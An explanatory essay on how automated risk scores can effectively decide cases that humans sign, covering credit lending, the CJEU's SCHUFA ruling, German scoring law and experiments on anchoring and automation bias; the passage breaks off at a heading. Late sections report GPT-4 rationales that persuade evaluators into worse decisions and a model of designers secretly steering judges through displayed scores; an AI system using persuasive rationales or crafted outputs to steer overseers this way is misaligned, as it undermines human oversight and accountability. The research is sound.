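# When an Automated Score Decides Although a Human Signs, and How to Audit It

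## What does it mean for a score to decide a case that a human signs?

A score is a number that a computer system gives to a case, usually an estimate of how likely some future event is, such as a borrower defaulting, a defendant missing a court date or a child coming to harm. Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and courts all use such scores. When the stakes are high, they often keep a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The usual justification is that the person will catch the computer's mistakes. Sometimes the person does, but in other cases the person approves whatever appears on the screen, and the score has in effect decided the case even though a human signed. Nobody can tell which happened from the signature alone.

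### From data to signature

Fernhill, an invented lender, receives an application for a loan of £8,000. Its software collects the applicant's income, existing debts, and repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people repay their debts. A statistical model fitted to Fernhill's past customers turns these data into a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default within two years. The software recommends approval if the score is below a cut-off of 10 per cent, set by Fernhill's managers, and refusal otherwise. A loan officer, the reviewer, sees the score and the recommendation and either signs or makes the opposite decision, which is called an override. The outcome is whether the borrower repays or defaults, which Fernhill learns only for people it lent to.

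*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) labels the data X, the estimated risk R(X), the threshold t, the decision D and the outcome Y. The recommendation depends only on whether R(X) exceeds t, but in practice D also depends on human judgement. Prediction work typically uses X and Y and leaves out D, so a team can build and test a model thoroughly without learning what reviewers do with it.

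American bank examiners use nearly the same vocabulary. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual with text dating from 2007, defines the cut-off as the point *below* which a bank refuses credit, because a high score there usually means a safe borrower. Lending to someone who failed the cut-off is a low-side override, and refusing someone who passed it is a high-side override. People also choose the cut-off, weighing more customers against more losses, but managers make that choice once for all applicants. If Fernhill's managers moved theirs from 10 to 8 per cent, every applicant between the two would go from "approve" to "refuse", although neither the applicants nor the model had changed.

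### Four roles for the same number

How much the score matters to an applicant depends partly on how Fernhill uses it. In the most limited use, the score is one piece of information among many. Fernhill could print it in the file without a recommendation, for the officer to read alongside payslips and notes of a conversation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a selective American university used a score in roughly this way. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone.

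When an officer receives a recommendation with a right to override it, the system has already turned the score into an action. The screen shows "refuse", and the officer has to press one of two buttons. An officer who disagrees now has to depart from the recommendation, and software can count those departures and a manager can ask about them.

A default goes further, because it stands unless someone acts. If Fernhill's refusals went out at midnight to every applicant for whom no officer had intervened, the officer's position would be quite different, even with the same wording on the screen. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find this difference between two levels of a much older scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next the human has a limited time to veto. They argue that this changes the kind of causal role the human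 has, because nothing can happen without approval, whereas a veto only gives the human a chance to stop what will otherwise happen.

Defaults can also be less binding than that. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score for the family. For some reports they see only the score. For others, the software pre-selects an answer, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's Department of Human Services. The software selects "screen in", meaning investigate, under a high-risk protocol, and "screen out" when the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors may change the selection and regularly do. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported 61 per cent agreement with the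 automatic screen-in between December 2016 and November 2018. So a default does not always decide the case, at least where staff feel free to change it.

In its remaining role, the score acts as a gate that determines whether a case proceeds, stops or reaches a human at all. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin interviewed people who work in lending, and its paper *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes the process as a traffic light. Green means immediate approval, red means immediate rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst for individual review. The front-desk employee who talks to the customer can see the score but has no authority over green or red cases. One credit risk expert told the interviewers that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision", which may well be right for the yellow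 cases. An analyst at such a bank could truthfully report paying little attention to scores, even though red applications are rejected because of their scores before any analyst sees them.

A process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale raise this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on how European data protection law applies to decisions made in several stages. The problem is more complicated when one company computes the score and another signs the refusal, as in the EU court's SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

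Lenders in the United States already have to know which stage of their process led to a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the rules for telling applicants why they were refused credit, requires the stated reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the lender refuses because of the score, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses, the reasons must come from what the person reviewed. If the application falls into a "gray band" and then fails a human assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. This makes sense as long as the person actually assesses the application, because if an officer merely repeats the score, the lender's notice describes a judgement that nobody made.

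### Decisiveness

The four roles describe how a score is meant to be used, but people may not follow that design. A reviewer may copy a score that managers offered only as information, or ignore a firm recommendation. A test of whether the score decides a case therefore has to examine the decision itself rather than the design.

Let D(s) be the final decision on an application when the officer sees score s and everything else is held constant, including the applicant, the documents, the officer and the officer's workload. The score is *decisive* in that case if D(s) differs from D(s′) for some other plausible score s′. Over a set of cases, decisiveness is the share in which the score is decisive.

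Two of Fernhill's applicants, Ms Osei and Mr Lind, both have a score of 12 per cent. The recommendation for both is refusal, and the same officer signs both refusals on the same morning. With Ms Osei, the officer looks at the score, sees that it is above the cut-off, and signs. At 8 per cent the officer would have signed an approval just as quickly, so D(12) is "refuse", D(8) is "approve", and the score is decisive. With Mr Lind, the officer reads the documents first and finds that the payslips are forged. The officer would have refused him at any score, so D(12) and D(8) are both "refuse" and the score is not decisive. In Fernhill's records, both cases have a score of 12, a recommendation to refuse, a refusal and a signature, so the two rows are identical.

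The officer's signature was necessary both times. Baum and Laux point out that a mandatory sign-off is a cause of the decision however routine it has become, since there is no decision without it. Even when a signature is necessary, the score can still determine which decision is made, as it did for Ms Osei. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists among the common errors the belief that there is no automated decision if a human is supervising. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

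A score can be decisive even when the officer does honest work. In a different version of Mr Lind's case, the officer opens his documents only because 12 per cent is above the cut-off, and refuses the application for an excellent reason. At 8 per cent, the officer would have approved it without checking the documents. The score is decisive here because it determined whether the officer looked at them.

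When we ask what the officer would have done with a different score, that score should be plausible, meaning one that Ms Osei could easily have had. An extreme score, such as a 95 per cent chance of default, would not be useful. Credit data provide many plausible alternatives. According to the FDIC chapter, when a lender fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may substitute the highest balance the customer ever ran up, which can make the customer look closer to the limit and lower the credit score. Modelling choices can also change a score. Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way but trained them on slightly different years of admissions data. The models had similar overall accuracy, yet they put 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

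Whether a score counts as decisive depends partly on the width of the plausible range. If Ms Osei's score could reasonably have been anything from 7 to 16 per cent, the range crosses the cut-off. For an applicant at 45 per cent, the whole range from 35 to 55 is on one side of the cut-off, so the score counts as not decisive even if the officer copies every recommendation without reading it. Anyone who reports a figure for decisiveness therefore has to state which alternative scores it covers.

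There is also a harder obstacle. The officer sees one score for Ms Osei and makes one decision, so nobody ever observes both D(12) and D(8) for her. Averages over many people are easier to get at. Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when the reviewer sees a more favorable score for the same person:

AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

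Here Y is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, "high" and "low" stand for the more and the less favourable score, and E means the average. (Liu and colleagues use Y for the outcome instead.) If 40 per cent of decisions are favourable with the better score and 30 per cent with the worse one, the sensitivity is 0.10, or ten percentage points. Nobody needs to know the correct decision to calculate the sensitivity, so it can be used in fields like admissions, where there may not be one.

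Sensitivity and decisiveness can still differ, because sensitivity is an average in which opposite reactions cancel. Let p be the share of people who succeed only with the better score, and q the share who succeed only with the worse one, perhaps because a reviewer distrusts numbers that look too good. Sensitivity is p − q, while decisiveness for that pair of scores is p + q. In the 40-and-30 example, decisiveness is at least 10 per cent and could be as high as 70. The two measures are equal if q is zero, which is often a reasonable assumption but not a certain one.

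### Accuracy, influence and whether the influence is welcome

A scoring system's influence depends on how its scores relate to decisions, and its accuracy on how they relate to outcomes. Accuracy includes whether people with high predicted risk default more often, and whether about a tenth of those scored at 10 per cent default, which is called calibration. Neither influence nor accuracy implies the other, but people who defend a scoring system tend to answer questions about its influence with evidence of its accuracy.

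An accurate score does not necessarily decide cases. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the risk score predicted the relevant outcomes well, and outcomes improved when workers had access to the tool. Yet the workers did not direct investigations towards the children with higher scores. They used other information to target their investigations better. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. An inaccurate score can also influence a decision. If a missing credit limit pushes Ms Osei's estimated risk above the cut-off and the officer signs regardless, the refusal is based on that error.

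Agreement between scores and decisions also does not show that the scores influenced the decisions. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, admission rates rose steadily with the score officers saw, but showing them the higher of two conflicting scores made no detectable difference on average. The model had learned from past admissions decisions, so it favoured many of the same applicants as the officers did. A Fernhill officer who never looked at the score would also often agree with it, because unpaid debts affect both the score and the officer's decision.

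Whether a score's influence is desirable depends on values and alternatives, and authorities differ on it. The FDIC chapter states that properly designed models are usually more reliable than subjective methods, and it advises banks to use overrides with considerable caution because "a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score". Data protection authorities worry that the human has too little influence. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, cites EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Fernhill's low override rate might therefore please a bank examiner but prompt a data protection inspector to investigate.

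The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. If a score predicts default better than loan officers do, letting it decide most applications may be the fairest thing Fernhill can do, and a reviewer who overrides it on a hunch may do harm. But the score must predict something relevant to the decision. Liu and colleagues note that some health systems select patients for extra care by predicted medical cost because billing records make cost easy to measure. Such a score could predict cost perfectly and still do poorly at identifying the sickest patients.

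A score's influence is hard to defend when an organisation hides it, denies it, or has never examined it. Suppose Fernhill writes to Ms Osei that an experienced officer weighed her circumstances. She will naturally reply with more about her circumstances: a new job, a letter from her employer. The error she needs to correct is a credit limit missing from the bureau's records, and Fernhill's letter gives her no reason to look for it.

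## Why did the EU's top court treat a credit score as a decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023 that a credit bureau can make a decision about a person just by calculating their score, even if the bureau doesn't grant or refuse loans itself. The score counts as a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The case began in July 2018, when a customer applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a loan service of the German bank TeamBank. The bank obtained a score of 85.96 per cent from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with records on 67.9 million people. High SCHUFA percentages are good, unlike Fernhill's, but TeamBank classed this one as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA's database held no record of missed payments by the applicant. These details come from PPC Land's *German court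 says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a news report on a later stage of the case.

The applicant, OQ, asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient, so it asked the CJEU whether the score might already be the decision.

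### The three conditions

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances or reliability. The CJEU reads this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

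The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because the regulation's introductory text mentions measures as well as decisions and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that the word could cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

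The Court found the second condition met in a single paragraph, because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question had already described the score as automatically produced. On the third condition, the Court relied on the finding that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low, which means that the score, at the very least, affects the applicant significantly.

Under this reasoning, human review makes very little difference. Suppose Fernhill bought its scores from a bureau and had an officer sign every refusal. If the bureau's calculation is the decision, the officer signs after it has been made, and the calculation is just as automated however careful the officer is. The officer's work matters only under the third condition, as evidence of how strongly Fernhill draws on the score. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), finds it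 curious that the Court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions. When discussing effects, it asked whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant, although that question would fit more naturally under "decision".

### An explanation that nobody had to give

The Court's other argument was that OQ might get no explanation of the score if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. When an organisation makes an automated decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe it but would generally not have it, since SCHUFA had calculated the score and kept the method secret. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection". It also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the law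 treated the score as mere preparation for somebody else's decision.

I find no such gap when one company does both jobs. The argument is convincing for the three-party case, but it supports a wider rule than the one the Court adopted.

The gap in protection exists however much a bank relies on SCHUFA's score. Even if the bank gave the score only moderate weight, an applicant whose record contained an error still could not learn from the bank or SCHUFA how the error had affected the score.

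Genicot points out that the ruling reaches well beyond credit, to any arrangement in which one organisation produces a score or profile that another uses. The Hamburg data protection commissioner drew a similar conclusion on the day of the judgment. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner compared credit bureaus with AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

### How strong is "strongly"?

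The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding about the score's influence. Whether Article 22 applies to a given score depends on how much that score influences the final decision, which is an empirical question, but the CJEU set no percentage and described no test for answering it.

Even the finding about "almost all cases" is weaker evidence than it looks, because a refusal rate doesn't show how many of those refused would have been approved with a better score. Suppose 1,000 Fernhill applicants have failing scores and officers refuse 970 of them. Suppose also that a better score never turns an approval into a refusal. If the officers would have approved 900 of the same 1,000 people with passing scores, the score was decisive for 870. If they would have approved only 80, because most of the files also showed unpaid debts or too little income, the score was decisive for 50.

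The Wiesbaden court observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal, even where the loan otherwise appeared worthwhile, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A better score would probably have changed the result for applicants refused in such cases. The CJEU's judgment contains no figures on them, however. An audit would have to compare decisions on similar files with different scores.

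Anja Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, writes that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. She also credits the ruling with closing gaps that a narrower reading would have left in three-party arrangements.

Another problem, raised by Genicot, is that a scorer's duties now depend on what its clients do. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that uses it as the only criterion, but not at one that weighs it with other evidence. Yet the GDPR requires the scorer to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. As a possible solution, Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision. American law offers a model, since it requires credit bureaus to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later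 used.

The objection is weaker where the scorer knows its client well. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had sent TeamBank a score called "Individual SCHUFA Scorecard TeamBank III", which was built for the EasyCredit business and incorporated TeamBank's own experience of defaults. A bureau that builds a model for one lender can ask that lender what it does with the results. It is harder to expect a bureau to ask the thousands of landlords, shops and phone companies that might buy a general score.

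### Who has to prove the influence?

German courts have disagreed about what evidence they need that a score influenced a decision. PayTechLaw describes several lower courts that inferred this influence from the way the market works. The regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of influence sufficient. The court in Bayreuth presumed that paying clients follow the score unless SCHUFA proves otherwise. It thought that in automated mass business, a negative SCHUFA result almost always leads to refusal. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations, and SCHUFA announced that it would appeal.

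Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required specific proof that the score determined a particular decision. They pointed out that German lending rules also require banks to consider income, collateral and assets. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich court (OLG München) found no right to an injunction against automated scoring unless the claimant sets out a decision that rested substantially on the score.

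A presumption that the score was decisive may be wrong about a lender that does examine each file, especially for large loans. But the stricter courts ask applicants for evidence that is hard for them to get. OQ saw one score and one refusal, and only the bank could look up what happened to similar applicants with better scores. A legal duty to consider income does not show that the score was not decisive, because a bank can check every applicant's income and still refuse everyone below the cut-off.

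Austria's highest administrative court took the stricter view in its judgment of 11 June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The case concerned a mail-order company that had looked up a man's credit score in 2019 and could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. A lower court had found that enough to give the man a right to an explanation. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone made a concrete decision about him, or that any such decision rested on the score.

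Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, seemed to be moving in the same direction when it heard a SCHUFA case on 18 June 2026. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that the judges provisionally favoured limiting the full right to information to cases with automated decision-making, which calculating a score does not necessarily involve. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026, and that ruling should guide the lower courts, rather than the remarks at the hearing.

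### What SCHUFA has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), another case about a credit assessment, the CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to a precise, transparent and intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind it. According to a paper from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, the purpose is to let them check the data and how the company processed them. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm itself. But according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, it cannot simply invoke trade secrecy and must disclose the relevant information in a dispute.

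After both rulings, the Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank had refused the loan. PPC Land reports that TeamBank had confirmed requesting the special score for every application and using it at several stages. The bank maintained that the score was one factor among many, but the court found that the bank relied on it strongly enough for Article 22 to apply. It reasoned that a lender with a specially built score must be giving it substantial weight. That is a sensible inference about TeamBank's general practice, but it does not establish what the bank would have done if OQ's score had been better.

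SCHUFA must now explain why OQ's own data produced a score of 85.96 per cent. It has to rank the factors by influence and describe how changes in her data would alter the score, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA, let the commissioner choose how, and allowed an appeal. Article 22 could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the amendments need legislative approval.

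### Germany's new scoring law

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring under the second exception. The only provision that might have done so was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation. If section 31 was invalid, SCHUFA had no legal basis for its scoring and was breaching the prohibition.

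Parliament replaced section 31 with a new section 37a. The Act appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's law gazette, on 18 May 2026, and the scoring rules took effect on 20 November 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and the legal affairs committee's reasons for it. Section 37a exempts scoring for contract decisions from the prohibition, so automated credit scoring can continue, but with conditions. Scorers may not score minors, and they may not use a person's name, age, sex or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health information.

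On request, scorers must disclose the personal data and criteria they used, the weights of the most influential criteria, what the score means, and who received it. The duty's wording does not mention how strongly a lender relied on the score, so applicants should avoid much of the argument over proving that reliance. However, vzbv still asks whether the new rules reliably cover every external credit score.

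People can also contest a decision that rests on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. In its cost estimate, the committee assumed 20,000 such challenges a year at 15 minutes each, including the time to obtain data and write a reply. The estimate does not set a time limit or define what the law requires of a review, but 15 minutes would leave little time for a fresh assessment.

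The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the draft's absolute ban on using address and account data, arguing that it would endanger established fraud prevention methods. The committee partly addressed this objection in its reasons, which state that automated address checks to prevent fraud in online shopping fall outside section 37a and remain subject to the general rules.

### SCHUFA's new score

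SCHUFA has since changed its score. The older system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, according to Blasek (2025). The new score uses twelve, each with a published number of points, so people can add up their own. PwC Legal describes a free digital account where they can see the score and the data behind it.

Consumer advice centres were still receiving complaints between March and May 2026, and vzbv collected some of them. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others had lost points for moving house or changing banks, and a 22-year-old complained that his short contract and housing histories counted against him. The advice centres had selected especially striking cases, so the collection doesn't show how common such problems are. But the 22-year-old's complaint shows why a ban on using age may achieve less than intended,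 because a young person can hardly have a long credit history.

The published points show applicants how SCHUFA calculated their score, but vzbv wants to know how they will learn what effect the score had on their application for a loan or a phone contract. SCHUFA cannot tell them this from its points table, because the effect depends on the lender's cut-off and on whether the lender's staff ever approve anyone below it.

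## What makes people follow a score they are free to reject?

A loan officer at Fernhill can turn any recommended refusal into an approval by pressing the other button. Laziness may explain why an officer almost never does this, but conscientious people also follow scores because of the order in which they see information, their workload, or what happens to them if an override goes wrong. Experiments support some of these explanations well, while others rest mostly on argument.

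### Seeing the number first

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information a person receives. If the officer sees "12 per cent" before opening Ms Osei's file, that number becomes the starting point. The officer adjusts it while reading, usually by too little, and may settle on 10 when they would have estimated 6 from the documents alone.

According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), public-sector systems usually show officials the score before asking for their decision. The software displays its assessment, and the official presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, without ever having to state an independent view.

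To test the effect of this sequence, the researchers asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the rating before judging each case, and the other judged first. In this experiment and a follow-up, wrong ratings made people less accurate, particularly when the ratings came first. Some of that difference may be ordinary persuasion, since the people who judged first had not yet seen the rating.

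Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that gives a cleaner comparison. Participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some saw the algorithm's estimate at the start, while others gave their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and revised theirs. The second group was more accurate, although both groups had the same information by the end.

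### Accepting the output without checking

An officer who anchors on the score still reads the file, whereas an officer with automation bias accepts the score without checking it against the other evidence. In a study of drug prescribing that Agudo and colleagues cite, prescribing errors rose by 56.9 per cent when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for a patient.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the system. A Fernhill officer might decide that the score is reliable for anyone with several late payments. The rule saves time and works for most applicants, but it gives the officer no reason to check whether a late payment in one file belongs to somebody else.

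Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, separated deference to machines from deference to advice in general. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two estimates for a given student never differed by more than two percentiles. A randomly chosen group of 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it freely.

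People in the first group chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and those who could adjust the estimates chose it 7 percentage points more often. They also followed the model's estimates more closely than the human ones. The two sets of estimates were almost the same, so the label seems to have caused the difference.

The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants changed estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less. In their Oxford Law Blogs post *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the two researchers call this probably the most problematic finding, because the human monitor is supposed to act as an emergency brake.

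I doubt that carelessness explains most of it. The participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and the model used nothing else. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, the model's estimate was far too low, but a careful reader would probably have guessed low as well. Reviewers who have only the model's inputs have little chance of catching its worst errors, however hard they try.

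### Explanations that persuade

Many organisations add written reasons to a score, hoping that reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. They assessed 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare and decided which should advance to the next round. The researchers randomly varied whether an evaluator worked alone, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

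Evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those working alone. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern verifiable facts. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

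These figures show that the rationales were persuasive, but not whether they led to worse decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a later version of the paper, the researchers compared the evaluators' choices with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions, and they rejected substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that evaluators were reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal.

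The panel's view is only a proxy for a proposal's real merit. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but the mechanism does not depend on a model being weak. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model generates its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, so the rationale is a plausible story rather than a record of how the model reached its result. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes but also produce more convincing rationales for those that remain.

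Other kinds of explanation have had mixed effects. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0 per cent of the time without an explanation, 62.5 per cent when they saw the features behind the recommendation, and 70.9 per cent when they saw predicted outcomes. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and lay people in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

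Explanations can also lead people to override a system. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system guessed from people's biographies whether they were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", rather than words relevant to the job. Participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

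### Too little time

Suppose a Fernhill officer has 40 files to finish in an eight-hour day. Reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, and signing one based on the score takes two. The officer can read at most 22 files properly and must sign the other 18 based on the score. Quick decisions without the score would be worse, so relying on it for those 18 files may be the best use of the day.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that more time would solve the problem. In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first experiment had to solve seven logic puzzles designed so that the first answer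 that comes to mind is wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers in some trials and wrong ones in others.

Compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. This is a gap of about 40 points, so the chatbot's answer determined whether people were correct in at least 40 per cent of cases. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

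In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave added time pressure. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a faulty one reduced accuracy with or without the pressure. The experiment used logic puzzles, which are quite different from loan files. A loan reviewer with 20 minutes can discover forged payslips, which nobody can do in two, but only if the reviewer uses the extra time to check.

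### Seeing the score without the evidence

Some reviewers could not check the score even with unlimited time, because their screen shows little else. Suppose Fernhill's recommendations are right for 90 of every 100 applicants, and an officer judging from a name, an age and an income would be right for 75. An officer who overrides the score at every disagreement will make 25 mistakes instead of ten. If nothing on the screen indicates which ten recommendations are wrong, the officer's best policy is to follow the score every time.

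That dependence gives power to whoever designs the score. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) ask how far a designer could steer a human decision-maker through recommendations alone. They assume the designer knows everything about the case, while the human sees only part of it.

Their simplest case is a loan manager who reacts to scores in a fixed way. The scores are probabilities of repayment, so high numbers are good, and the manager treats large probabilities as smaller than they are. If the screen shows a probability *n*, the manager acts as if it were

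*g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))*

An applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.80 is then treated as if it were 0.67. A designer who knows this formula can work backwards and display 0.94, which the manager will treat as 0.80. The designer then gets the decision it wanted, even though the manager makes the final decision.

The same method can counteract a bias or create one. Xu and Dean imagine a judge who is more lenient towards women than towards men with the same score. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man, the designer displays 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. The designer can learn the judge's habits from old records, without having shown any false scores. Under the model's assumptions, the records need only include some people who looked identical to the judge but had different scores, because the judge's decisions about them reveal how the judge responds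 to the number. Control fails only if no displayed score would get the judge to go as far as the designer wants.

A manager who discovers the trick will start to discount the scores. Xu and Dean show that exact scores stop being credible if the designer and the decision-maker want different things and both act strategically. The designer can then communicate at most a range that contains the true value.

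As a simplified example, suppose the repayment probabilities of Fernhill's applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the officer chooses how generous an offer to make on the same scale. Fernhill's managers want the offer to equal the applicant's repayment probability, but the officer wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the screen showed exact probabilities, the officer would add 0.1 to each. The managers would respond by understating them, the officer would add more, and so on.

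Two broad bands avoid this spiral. The screen could show "lower" for every probability below 0.7 and "higher" for the rest. The officer then does best to take the middle of the band and add 0.1, which gives offers of 0.45 and 0.95. For an applicant at exactly 0.7, both offers miss the managers' target by 0.25. The managers prefer the smaller offer for applicants below 0.7 and the larger one for those above it, so they have no reason to lie about the band. The officer knows this and can believe the screen. If the officer wanted offers to be 0.25 or more above the managers' target, no message would be credible, so the officer would do best to ignore the screen.

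This officer is attentive, understands the managers' motives and disagrees with them, yet the band on the screen still determines every offer because it contains information the officer cannot get elsewhere. So even a careful person may defer to a score. However, the managers give up precision to gain this influence, since an applicant at 0.1 and one at 0.6 now receive the same offer.

The model leaves out anything that only the reviewer knows. Mr Lind's forged payslips would give an officer grounds to reject a favourable score, and the designer could not allow for them in advance. Xu and Dean acknowledge this limit and also warn of "accountability laundering", in which a designer secretly controls decisions for which human judges remain answerable.

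### What an override costs the reviewer

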